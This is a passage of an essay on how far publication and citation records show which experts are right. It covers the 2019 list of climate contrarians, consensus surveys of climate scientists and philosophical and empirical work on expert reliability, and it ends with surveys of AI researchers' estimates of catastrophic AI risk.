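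Scott Denning was the most embarrassing name on the list. He is an atmospheric scientist at Colorado State University who supports the IPCC's conclusions. He was included because he had spoken at Heartland conferences, where he went to argue with the sceptics. He had shared a Twitter post praising the study, apparently without knowing that it classed him as a contrarian.

In their addendum, Petersen and colleagues defined contrarians as the people who appeared in their three sources, so Denning counts as one. They justified this by saying that most of those people had demonstrably spread contrarian views or had represented such views for organisations or the media. They also defined the views more broadly than the 2010 categories, which referred to a single finding. Someone who accepted that humans were the main cause of warming, but doubted that its effects were significant or that nearly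 all scientists agreed, would still count as a contrarian.

Curry also alleged that the authors had deleted her, Roger Pielke Jr., the economist Richard Tol and others from the ranking of most-cited scientists. The addendum confirmed that eight people had qualified for both groups and that the authors had listed them only as contrarians. Some had been ranked among the scientists by mistake, because they shared a surname with a prolific climate scientist. A few had made considerable contributions to climate research.

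Curry called this "cherry picking", which is too harsh as far as the totals go, because keeping the eight with the contrarians added their citations to the weaker side and narrowed the gap. But doing so hid the overlap between the categories, and Westerling's remark about thin credentials was plainly untrue of some people it covered. The authors then pointed out that eight out of 386 is about 2 percent, roughly the level of dissent one would expect from surveys of scientists. That comparison is worthless because, by their own account, several of the eight were name-matching errors.

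### "It's time to stop giving these people visibility"

In the paper, Petersen and his co-authors asked journalists to reduce the "disproportionate attention" that contrarians received. Petersen was blunter in the press release, saying, "It's time to stop giving these people visibility," and describing the study's methods as a way to hold people and media outlets "accountable". He told DeSmog that it wasn't clear to him why sceptics were "even in the conversation" (*Climate Deniers Receive More Media Attention Than Climate Scientists*, 2019). DeSmog said it had played no part in the research beyond supplying some of the names.

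In *Nature Communications Creates a Scientist Blacklist*, Wood responded for the National Association of Scholars, an American group that campaigns on academic freedom and is unrelated to the National Academy of Sciences. He called the study "a fancy-dress version of book burning" and accused its authors of using guilt by association, because they had not examined any argument made by anyone on the list. On 19 August the National Association of Scholars (2019) published letters asking Google, Facebook and Twitter to promise not to make sceptical material harder to find.

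Wood was right about the arguments, and right that the press release called for excluding people. He was less convincing in saying that the media should be expected to give two camps roughly equal attention when opinion is broadly divided between them. Climate scientists are not broadly divided, which is why the authors objected to equal coverage.

The word "blacklist" fits the 2019 study much better than the 2010 paper, because the 2019 authors released the names, took many of them from a hostile website and told journalists to stop featuring those people. There is little evidence that the study caused harm. Curry linked it to *Forbes* removing an article about the astrophysicist Nir Shaviv, but according to Hood's report, *Forbes* removed the article in the week before the study came out.

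Petersen had offered a better rule in the same press release. He said the proper counterpoint to a climate scientist was another legitimate scientist who could show competing data or point out mistakes. A reporter who worked from the list would drop John Christy, Curry and Perry. Under Petersen's rule, the reporter would have no reason to call Perry but could still call Christy about satellite temperatures or Curry about uncertainty.

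### How the journal handled the names

The published article named the 100 scientists with the most media coverage but replaced the contrarians' names with anonymous labels "to foster privacy". The Competitive Enterprise Institute pointed out that the supplementary material linked to a file that named all 386 contrarians in order of media visibility.

The journal withdrew the supplement within days. The notice that replaced it cited "concerns regarding the identification of individuals", as quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Enlisting peer-reviewed science in the climate crusade* (2019), a critical blog post. Pielke Jr. had already written to the editor by then. His father, whom both studies had classed as a dissenter, wrote to complain that removing the file without admitting an error was not enough. Christopher Monckton, a British sceptic, sent the journal a notice alleging fraud, libel and breach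 of privacy.

On 29 August, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) published *Author Correction*, reporting that they had removed names from three of the article's figures, including the chart that ranked the scientists. *Author Correction* gave no reason and did not mention the list of contrarians. The individual-level files in the data archive are now marked "ANONYMIZED". The addendum five months later kept everyone in the group and maintained that the study's overall message had not changed.

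Taking the file down did little to protect anyone's privacy. According to the National Association of Scholars, copies were already circulating widely, and the three sources were public websites. Some of those listed did not want privacy. Morano's employer boasted that he ranked first and wrote that the list "reads like an honor roll".

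## Does agreement rise with publication record when scientists are surveyed?

In their 2010 study, Anderegg and colleagues found few unconvinced researchers at the top of their publication ranking, but they inferred researchers' opinions without asking them. In a survey, scientists state their own opinions. Survey teams can also draw their samples from a staff directory or an index of journals, which brings in scientists who have never signed a petition or worked for the IPCC. In their August reply, Anderegg and colleagues cited two such surveys as a check on their result.

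The better known of the two, published by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman in 2009, surveyed Earth scientists at universities and government research centres, mostly American. They wrote to 10,257 people, and 3,146 (31 percent) replied. Of these, 82 percent agreed that human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. According to Skeptical Science, agreement was 77 percent among scientists who were not climatologists and did not publish, and about 97 percent among climatologists who published actively on climate change. That last group had only 77 people, 75 of whom said yes. The question was also easier to agree with than the IPCC's finding, since a "significant" contribution need not be more than half.

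### A survey that invited the dissenters

Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming*, used wording much closer to the IPCC's. They asked what fraction of the warming since the mid-20th century was due to the human-caused increase in greenhouse gases. The answer options ranged from less than zero to more than 100 percent. More than 100 percent makes sense because aerosols, fine particles that mostly reflect sunlight, have cancelled some of the warming from these gases.

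The survey ran in March and April 2012. Strengers, Verheggen and Vringer (2015), in *Climate Science Survey*, report that about 6,000 of the names came from a search for papers on global warming or global climate change published between 1991 and 2011. About 500 more came from recent papers and about 2,000 from Prall's database, with some overlap. The 2010 study also drew names from Prall's database, but the survey did not rely on that study's guesses about what people thought.

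Prall's names included about 200 signers of dissenting statements, whom the team invited so that the main criticisms of climate science would be represented. In all, the team contacted about 6,550 people, and 1,868 (29 percent) answered the first question. Dissenters made up almost 5 percent of respondents, or about 90 people, so roughly 45 percent of the dissenters must have replied, a higher rate than among the rest.

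Agreement rose with the number of peer-reviewed climate papers that respondents said they had written. Verheggen (2014), in *FAQ for the article "Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming"*, reports that 90 percent of those with more than ten papers considered greenhouse gases the largest or joint-largest cause of recent warming, compared with about 85 percent of all respondents. This comparison understates the difference, because the second group includes the first. On the question about fractions, 89 percent of the 623 people with more than ten papers chose an answer above half, as did 84 percent of all 1,461 who gave a definite answer. The figure for everyone else was therefore about 80 percent:

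(0.84 × 1,461 − 0.89 × 623) / (1,461 − 623) ≈ 0.80

Those percentages leave out the 407 people who answered "unknown", "I don't know" or something else. Counting them as not agreeing would lower the overall figure from 84 to about 66 percent. In *Survey confirms scientific consensus on human-caused global warming*, Verheggen presumes that many people found the question hard, since fewer gave such answers when he and his colleagues asked only how strong each cause had been. That is plausible, because the sample included people who study the effects of warming or ways to limit it. Still, "84 percent of scientists" is too generous, because the figure covers only those who were willing to name a fraction.

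The decision to invite dissenters also widened the gap between 80 and 89 percent. About half of the dissenters who replied had published on climate only outside peer-reviewed journals, which put them at the bottom of the publication scale. If all 45 or so rejected the IPCC finding, leaving them out would raise agreement among the less-published from 80 to about 85 percent and roughly halve the gap. Self-reporting probably narrowed it. Respondents whom the team had tagged as unconvinced claimed more papers than Google Scholar listed for them, so some may have been placed in too high a publication group, lowering agreement there.

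Contributors to the 2007 IPCC report agreed more than any of the publication groups did. This supports the 2010 study's assumption that such contributors accepted the report's main finding. Verheggen attributes their higher agreement to expertise, though he notes that a smaller survey by Dennis Bray found no difference between IPCC authors and other scientists.

### Checking the publication counts

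Doran repeated his survey ten years later with new colleagues, and the results appeared in *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021). In September 2019 they wrote to 10,929 people on a list of geoscience faculty, and 2,780 (25 percent) replied. They did not add anyone to the sample for holding a particular opinion. They also looked up how many climate papers the self-described climate experts had published, which removed the main weakness of the 2012 survey.

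The 2019 question was stricter than Doran's earlier one. Respondents had to say whether the Earth was getting warmer mostly because of human activity, and LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved* reports that 91.1 percent of the 2,548 who answered agreed. Agreement was 98.7 percent among 153 people whose expertise the team had confirmed, and 100 percent among those with at least 20 climate papers between 2015 and 2019.

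The difference between 98.7 and 100 percent is two people. The rise from about 91 percent among everyone else to nearly 99 percent among confirmed experts is based on far more answers. But it is much smaller than the rise in 2009, because by 2019 most geoscientists who knew little about climate research also agreed.

About three-quarters of the scientists invited to each of these surveys did not take part. If dissenters were more likely to reply than other scientists, as they seem to have been in 2012, the surveys understate agreement. This would distort the comparison between more and less published scientists only if dissenters' extra tendency to reply differed between the two groups, and nobody knows whether it did.

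### Who counts as an expert?

A 2016 paper led by John Cook, the founder of Skeptical Science, combined the earlier surveys with studies of signatures and published papers. It concluded, in the words of Skeptical Science's *It's settled*, that "90–100% of climate experts agree on human-caused global warming". Cook and his co-authors, several of whom had run the surveys, also found that agreement generally rose with expertise. They defined an expert as someone who had published peer-reviewed research on climate.

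Cook and his colleagues were answering the economist Richard Tol, who had criticised an earlier study of Cook's in *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'*. Tol argued that Cook's figure of 97 percent was out of line with previous results, and pointed to groups within the surveys that agreed much less. Only 47 percent of economic geologists, who study deposits of minerals and fuels, agreed in the 2009 survey, and only 7 percent of known dissenters did in the 2012 survey. The dissenters' figure is useless as a measure of scientific opinion, because Verheggen's team had invited them for their dissent. The figure for economic geologists is a real finding about that group, but they generally aren't experts on what is warming the planet.

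Tol had a stronger case when he suggested that the answer depends on who counts as an expert. Cook and his co-authors used different criteria for different surveys. For one they required more than ten climate papers, for another they required climate to be the main subject of a person's publications, and for a third they accepted any working Earth scientist with a doctorate. The definition of agreement also varied, and in one case this made a large difference.

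*Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming* (Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues, 2014) surveyed members of the American Meteorological Society, who include forecasters and broadcasters as well as researchers. Of 7,062 members, 1,854 answered, or 26 percent. Among climate scientists who published mostly on climate, 93 percent thought humans had contributed to the warming of the past 150 years, the figure used in the 2016 synthesis. Only 78 percent thought humans had caused most of it. The shortfall may be partly due to the long period in the question, because the evidence for a human cause is much stronger for recent decades. Six members wrote in to say they would have answered differently about the last 50 years.

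The meteorologists' answers also show which differences in publishing are most closely linked to agreement. The table gives the share of each group who said the warming was mostly human-caused. Publication records cover the previous five years.

| Area of expertise | Publishes mostly on climate | Publishes mostly on other subjects | Does not publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science | 78% of 124 | 71% of 82 | 38% of 26 |
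| Meteorology and atmospheric science | 61% of 61 | 57% of 501 | 35% of 641 |
| All respondents | 73% of 231 | 62% of 790 | 37% of 800 |

Most of the rise in agreement is between people who publish nothing and people who publish on subjects other than climate. Among meteorologists, agreement is only four points higher for those who publish mainly on climate than for those who publish on other subjects. So, at least in this society, the pattern may reflect other differences between researchers and forecasters as much as detailed knowledge of the climate.

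### Learning the evidence or choosing the field

Climate scientists may be more likely to accept human-caused warming because they have learned the evidence. People who already accept it may also be more likely to enter climate research and stay in it. The same concern arises with AI safety, which attracts people already worried about AI. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

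If learning is responsible, individual scientists should change their minds as the evidence improves, even in fields that nobody enters out of concern for the climate. If self-selection is responsible, students heading for climate research should agree more than their classmates before they have studied it, and doubters should be more likely to leave. Some findings fit both explanations. According to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*, agreement in the 2019 survey rose with the number of years a person had worked on climate change, which could be because people learned more over those years or because doubters left.

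The change in other fields is better evidence for learning. Between the 2009 and 2019 surveys, agreement rose from 47 to 84 percent among economic geologists and from 64 to 91 percent among meteorologists, even though the later question asked people to accept more. The first meteorology figure comes from only 36 people, so the geologists are the stronger case. Retirement and recruitment could explain some of the change. But if those who left were a cross-section of the field and every newcomer agreed, the share of economic geologists replaced (*t*) would have to satisfy:

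0.47 + 0.53*t* = 0.84, so *t* ≈ 0.70

Turnover alone could explain the rise in agreement only if seven in ten economic geologists had been replaced in ten years. Fewer would have needed replacing if mostly doubters left, and the people who replied in 2019 may have differed from those who replied in 2009, but many economic geologists probably changed their minds.

In another survey of the American Meteorological Society, which Skeptical Science summarises, almost 20 percent of respondents said their opinion on climate change had shifted in the past five years, and the great majority of these had become more convinced that the climate was changing. Their reasons included new research, evidence they had seen at first hand, and the consensus among climate scientists. Someone persuaded by the consensus has learned something, but has not done so by weighing the evidence about the climate.

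Deference of this kind may be common. Stenhouse and colleagues compared several possible influences on members' views and found that the strongest predictor was how much agreement a member saw among climate scientists. Political ideology came second, with liberals more likely to accept a human cause. Expertise, measured by field, degree and publications, was the weakest of the four predictors of views on the cause. They concluded that treating expertise as the one dominant influence was "simplistic to the point of being incorrect".

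That conclusion is fair, but their analysis probably understates the importance of expertise. People who work on climate know more about what their colleagues think, so controlling for perceived agreement removes part of the effect of working in the field. The direction of influence is also uncertain, as Stenhouse and colleagues acknowledged. People often assume that others share their opinions, so a meteorologist who is already convinced may for that reason think that most climate scientists are too. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, a 2024 paper based on a survey of IPCC authors, reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 between what respondents expected to happen to the climate and what they thought their peers expected.

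Stenhouse and colleagues found that expertise still predicted agreement after they controlled for political ideology, so liberals choosing climate science cannot fully explain the link. But they did not ask members what they had thought about warming before choosing a career, and concern about the climate could draw people into the field whatever their politics.

A 1991 Gallup poll fits poorly with the self-selection account. It asked 400 members of two American scientific societies whether human-induced greenhouse warming was already occurring, and 66 percent said yes. Among the 97 who were doing research on global warming, 67 percent did. If the field had mainly attracted people who were already convinced, agreement should have been much higher among those researchers even then. A gap that appeared later, as the evidence grew stronger, is what one would expect if specialists learned of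 that evidence first. One small poll is weak evidence, though, and Americans had not yet split along party lines over warming, so self-selection may have become stronger since.

In the 2012 survey, respondents who knew more about the cooling effect of aerosols were more likely to say that greenhouse gases had caused more than 100 percent of the observed warming. This is a more specific sign of learning, because general sympathy with the mainstream view would not by itself lead anyone to that answer. It makes sense only to someone who knows that something else has been cooling the planet.

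Learning, some of it second-hand, therefore better explains why agreement grew over time. Researchers don't yet know how much of the gap between climatologists and other scientists in a given year it explains, because these surveys questioned people who were already well into their careers. To find out, researchers would have to question science students before they specialised and again years later, including those who had left research.

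## Do publication and citation records show who is likely to be right?

If specialists accept human-caused warming partly because they have learned the evidence, a scientist with a long record of climate research should be more likely to be right about it than one without. But an outsider can't infer from this how much more likely, or whether the most-cited specialist is more reliable than the fiftieth most-cited. Philosophers have asked which signs of expertise an outsider can trust, and a few researchers have tested whether respected experts give more accurate answers.

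### What an outsider can go on

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot judge the question itself. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. Publication and citation counts most directly measure reputation, which is separate from expertise in this sense.

He lists five things the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, other experts' appraisals of them (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their past success. The 2010 study used agreement and appraisals. The share of convinced researchers at the top of the ranking measures agreement, and publications and citations reflect appraisals by reviewers and colleagues.

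The consensus among climate scientists and the weak records of dissenters overlap as evidence, so anyone who treats them as two separate reasons for belief is counting some of the evidence twice. Goldman points out that established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the authorities consider fundamental, so a credential is partly a record of agreement. Citations are less closely tied to agreement, because critics cite work too. Still, if climate scientists seldom use a dissenter's papers because they think his conclusions are wrong, his low citation count is partly another measure of the consensus.

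Experts' interests are often easier to discover than their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with nonprofit sponsors, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for a novice to detect. For example, researchers competing with other fields for money might habitually overstate their evidence, and their colleagues would have the same reason not to object. Comparing records within the field cannot reveal such a bias.

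Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others do not, and a novice can recognise this without learning astronomy. Neither count in the 2010 study measures whether a scientist's predictions came true.

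*Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment*, an article about health advice, argues that some philosophers are too optimistic about ordinary people's ability to apply tests like these.

### When another expert adds nothing

A novice might expect each additional expert who agrees to strengthen the case. Goldman shows with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, that this depends on how the additional expert reached the opinion. If expert X already believes a claim, learning that Y believes it too multiplies the odds that the claim is true by:

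P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

If Y copies everything X believes, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. The odds also stay the same if Y follows X only 40 percent of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

Suppose, for illustration, that a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true before anyone consults an expert, and that an expert who judges it independently is right 70 percent of the time.

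| Experts who say the claim is true | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Two, the second always copying the first | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Two, the second copying half the time | 3.1 to 1 | 75% |
| Two, independent | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| Five, four of them copying the first | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Five, independent | 69 to 1 | 99% |

The same arithmetic applies when experts disagree. If the 97 convinced researchers in the 2010 study's top 100 amounted to only five independent judgments, and the three unconvinced had each reached their own, the odds in favour of the majority would be:

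(0.7 / 0.3)^(5 − 3) ≈ 5.4

That is a probability of 84 percent, which is much weaker support for the majority than 97 independent judgments against three would give. With ten independent judgments on the majority side, the probability would be over 99 percent. The majority does not need to contain 97 independent judgments, but an outsider needs some idea of how many it does contain.

Scientists can influence one another and still be partly independent. Goldman's example is a researcher who listens to a colleague's reasons, looks for objections the colleague has missed, and agrees only after answering them. He thinks a novice can often presume some independence among scientists, because they have reason to criticise each other's work. Climate research supports this presumption more than most fields do, since the case for human-caused warming draws on greenhouse physics and many kinds of observation.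 But there is also some copying. The best predictor of what American meteorologists thought about the cause of warming was how much agreement they thought there was among climate scientists.

Curry makes a similar argument from the other side in *How we fool ourselves. Part II* (2021), on her blog. She accepts that agreement is "a strong indicator of truth" when many people have reached it freely and independently, but adds that career pressures and biases entrenched in journals, universities and funding agencies can lead a subfield astray for decades. Her disagreement with Goldman's presumption is therefore about how climate science works, so philosophy cannot settle it. The fact that some scientists dissent is mild evidence against her, since it shows that scientists can disagree in public. It also fits Dellsén's view that a consensus with some dissent can be better evidence than unanimity.

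Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's point about copied opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion could, for example, be evidence that the leader is reliable. If a chemist defers to a colleague after watching her be right for 20 years, his deference gives an outsider some reason to trust her. Deference in science can therefore have some value as evidence. Goldman's formula can account for this, because such a chemist is less likely to follow someone who is usually wrong.

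### What a citation count leaves out

Eika and Sandnes (2022), in *Starstruck by journal prestige and citation counts*, asked 148 students what made a research paper look trustworthy when they saw only its reference. Citation count and publication date influenced the students most, while author names and publication type mattered less.

Eika and Sandnes consider this trust unjustified, since critics' citations count too and an author can raise the total through self-promotion. They add that even a critical citation shows that the work was a relevant part of the discussion. The distinction between relevance and correctness matters for the 2010 study because people who reject a scientist's explanation of the temperatures will still cite a widely used temperature record he built, and their citations raise his count as much as anyone else's.

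The study also counted citations from other fields, which are weaker evidence still. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a review of research, that superior performance in one domain transfers little to others. Freeman Dyson's physics citations, though good evidence about his physics, were therefore weak evidence about his view of the climate.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

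The most direct test of whether status predicts accuracy is to ask experts questions with checkable answers. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (*Expert Status and Performance*, 2011) did this with 123 people at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, on subjects such as public health, biosecurity and frog biology. The participants ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications.

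Participants first rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do. They then estimated between five and ten quantities in their own field. The correct answers came from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. After seeing and discussing everyone's estimates, participants answered again in private.

The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings correlated at 0.68 to 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match), even where most participants had met only through one-minute introductions. People with more years of experience got higher ratings in every workshop, and people with more publications got them in five of the six. But the ratings hardly predicted accuracy. The correlation between people's ratings and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round and from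 −0.47 to 0.12 in the second. A negative number means higher-rated people were closer to the truth. None of the 12 correlations was statistically significant.

Burgman and colleagues concluded that status was a poor guide to performance, but their data are also consistent with higher-rated experts doing slightly better. Nine of the 12 correlations favoured those experts, and with only 13 to 25 people in a workshop, even a moderate correlation could easily miss statistical significance. Weighted by workshop size, the correlations average about −0.18 in each round. A correlation that size would account for only about 3 percent of the variation in people's errors, so status would be of little use for choosing between two particular experts.

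The study is weaker evidence about publication counts. It correlates accuracy with colleagues' ratings, which were only loosely related to how much someone had published. Nearly everyone in the workshops also had relevant training, so the results concern differences among people who already know the subject. Burgman and colleagues cite earlier research showing that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do.

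This suggests that a publication record is more useful for setting a minimum level of experience than for ranking researchers. In the 2010 study, about 80 percent of the unconvinced had fewer than 20 climate publications, which helps an outsider identify people who had hardly worked on the subject. There is much less reason to think a climatologist with 400 publications is more likely to be right than one with 80.

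Discussion also improved average accuracy in all six workshops. Afterwards, the group's average estimate was about as good as the initial estimate of its best-regarded member or better, although in one workshop that member's was slightly more accurate. A reader who wants to know what is warming the planet should therefore give more weight to climate scientists' collective view than to the opinion of the most famous one, as Anderegg and his co-authors also advised.

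Public fame may be an even worse guide to who is right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts' forecasts over roughly two decades and found that the experts most in demand from the media were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. But his subjects were mostly commentators on politics and economics, and being in demand from reporters is different from being cited by scientists.

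### Weighting experts by citations

Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, tested citations more directly. They used data from a European and American study of nuclear power accidents, in which panels of specialists estimated, for example, how radioactive material spreads through the air. The specialists on seven panels of four to eight members had also answered 8 to 55 test questions whose true answers became known.

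The researchers combined each panel's answers in three ways. The first gave every expert equal weight. The second weighted experts by how many papers by other panel members cited them. The third, called performance-based weighting, weighted experts by their results on the test questions.

The experts had given ranges as well as best guesses, so Cooke and colleagues could check whether the true values fell inside the ranges as often as they should. The table shows the resulting statistical accuracy scores. A score near zero means that an expert who judged their own uncertainty accurately would almost never score that low by chance.

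| Panel | Weighted by citations | Equal weights | Weighted by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Radiation doses inside the body | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Food chain, soil and plants | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Food chain, animals | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Fallout in rain | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.26 |
| Fallout in dry weather | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.66 |
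| Spread through the air | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Citation weights did better than equal weights on three panels, worse on two and about the same on the other two. When Cooke and colleagues also rewarded experts for giving narrower ranges, they found that citation weights did better on four panels. They called the picture "rather mixed", which seems right for so few panels. Citation weights did somewhat better than equal weights overall, but they made the combined answer much worse on early health effects.

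The individual scores explain why the results were so uneven. On the panel about doses inside the body, the two most-cited experts had the best and the worst statistical accuracy of the six. On the early health panel, one of the best performers had no citations from the others. When Cooke and colleagues removed that person, the accuracy of the performance-weighted answer fell from 0.39 to 0.02. They warned that choosing only experts with citations could be "very dangerous". An editor who ignored scientists with few citations would take the same risk.

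Performance weights came first on every panel, but they had an advantage because the researchers set them using the same test questions on which they then compared the three methods. The comparison between citation weights and equal weights doesn't have this problem, since neither was set using those questions.

More recent work has not settled how much performance weighting helps. In a draft paper, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested several ways of combining experts' estimates against a plain average of their middle estimates. Using the experts' full ranges improved predictions by 58 percent with performance weights and by 29 percent with equal weights. If those figures hold up, about half of the improvement came from using the ranges, which required no judgment about which experts were better. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated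 Expert Judgements*, describe continuing disagreement about whether performance weights are better than equal ones. According to Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, the answer depends on how precisely one can estimate the weights. Precise estimates are hard to get from only a few test questions, because an expert may score well by luck.

Test questions are also hard to write for the dispute that the 2010 study was about. Burgman and colleagues recommend questions like those the experts will face in the real decision. Nobody has a set of other planets with known causes of warming, so a test would have to use narrower questions, such as next year's sea ice or the results of an unpublished experiment. Doing well on those would be some evidence of good judgment about the cause of recent warming, but weaker evidence than a weather forecaster's record gives about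 tomorrow's rain forecast. Experts' reluctance to be tested may be a smaller obstacle than one might expect, since only one of the 124 people at the workshops refused to take part in the scoring.

### Acting before history gives its verdict

Aarstad's objection that the dominant view might turn out to be wrong applies to all of this evidence. Anderegg and colleagues answered that governments have to manage risks before they know whether that view is right. They also dismissed claims of groupthink in climate science as lacking data.

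The argument about risk is easy to put in numbers. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 10 percent:

1 / 10 = 0.10

A government in that position does not need to decide whether the experts are 84 or 99 percent likely to be right, because either figure is far above the threshold. The experts might be wrong, as Aarstad points out, but that possibility would not change the decision.

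However, the reply does not show that publication records are useful evidence. A government still has to estimate the probability somehow, and records help only if they are related to being right. The argument also applies equally to minorities. If a few well-informed dissenters warned of a disaster that most of their colleagues thought unlikely, a 15 percent chance that the dissenters were right would justify the same precaution. Anderegg and colleagues could use the argument comfortably because in climate science the majority was also the side giving the warning.

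They were right that the critics had offered no measurements of groupthink. But Goldman's analysis implies that defenders of a consensus also have to consider independence, and publication counts contain almost no information about it.

### Judging the claims: the 2025 Energy Department report

An outsider can avoid some of these problems by asking what other specialists found when they checked a particular argument. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report on how greenhouse gas emissions affect the American climate. Its five authors were John Christy, Judith Curry, Roy Spencer, Ross McKitrick and Steven Koonin, a physicist who had served in the department under President Obama.

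A reader could not have judged from their records whether to believe the report. Three of the five are climate scientists, and Christy had contributed to the IPCC's 2007 volume, so the publication minimum that excluded most petition signers in 2010 would be of little use here. The near-consensus on what caused the warming would also be of little use, because much of the report was about the warming's effects.

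Andrew Dessler, an American climate scientist, and his colleagues responded with a 450-page review. Dessler (2026) writes in *The Fix is Still In* that they found the report selectively misquoted research, left out results that contradicted it, and made simple errors because its authors had not understood the science. Dessler is hardly neutral, since he calls the report "fossil-fuel propaganda". But readers can check these charges by comparing the report with the papers it allegedly misrepresents, which they can't do with a complaint about someone's credentials. Judging whether an omitted result was important still takes expertise.

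Goldman suggests that readers who can't follow the science watch how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns that this differs from debating skill, and that a quick, smooth answer may only show good coaching. The method works best in writing, where anyone can see which objections each expert has answered.

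Dessler's main complaint about the procedure was that nobody could require answers to reviewers' comments. A journal editor decides whether authors have dealt with these comments, and usually asks for a reply to each one. The IPCC appoints review editors to each chapter for the same purpose. Authors who act as their own editors can dismiss any comments they dislike. This applies to mainstream scientists as much as to dissenters, and it is fair to hold Dessler's own review to the same standard.

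Despite the dispute, Florida's government cited the report in February 2026 to question what it called the "so-called climate crisis", as part of an effort to cut local spending (Aton and Waldman, 2026, *Florida DOGE embraces Trump's disputed climate report*). In November 2026 Dessler wrote that one of the report's authors had told him of a revised version responding to the criticism. He said scientists would regard it as a sham unless it followed the usual procedure, and he did not expect it to. If the authors publish replies to each criticism, a reader could pick a dozen at random and check them against the papers they cite. That would be better evidence about the report than any count of its authors' publications.

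## Do prominent machine learning researchers and safety specialists see AI risk differently?

Safety specialists tend to worry more about a catastrophe from AI than other researchers do, but little evidence suggests that highly cited machine learning researchers see the danger differently from less-cited ones. Machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, underlies nearly all current AI. AI safety is a smaller field that studies how advanced systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A researcher can be prominent in machine learning as a whole without expertise in safety, much as Freeman Dyson was eminent in physics but had hardly worked on climate.

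The disputed claim is that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a similarly severe catastrophe. The IPCC's finding explained warming that thermometers had already recorded, whereas this claim is a forecast about something that has never happened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for estimating the probability, which researchers often call "p(doom)". Each estimate depends on one person's judgment of how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond.

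AI researchers have disagreed about AI risk since at least the early 1970s, when the British computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 colleagues about the danger that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the danger negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine learning authors several times. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

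Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assigned at random. The median answer was 5 percent for whether future AI advances would cause this, with or without a 100-year limit, and 10 percent for whether humans' inability to control AI would cause it. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Many respondents were probably giving a rough impression of the danger, so a gap of a few points between two groups who answered different questions means very little.

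The wording of a question can affect answers far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other rare events.

Surveys also set very different thresholds for a catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 international experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so a respondent could give such an estimate and still think extinction absurd.

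### Do the most-cited researchers worry less?

The survey most like the 2010 climate study is more than a decade old. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a survey in 2013 to the 100 living AI authors with the most citations in a Microsoft database. They sent the same questions to members of the Greek AI association and to people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-level abilities.

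Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". In a separate question, they estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level.

| Group | Replies | Existential catastrophe (mean) | Far beyond humans within 30 years (median) |
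|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 50% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 6% | 55% |
| AI theory conference | 43 of 88 | 18% | 60% |
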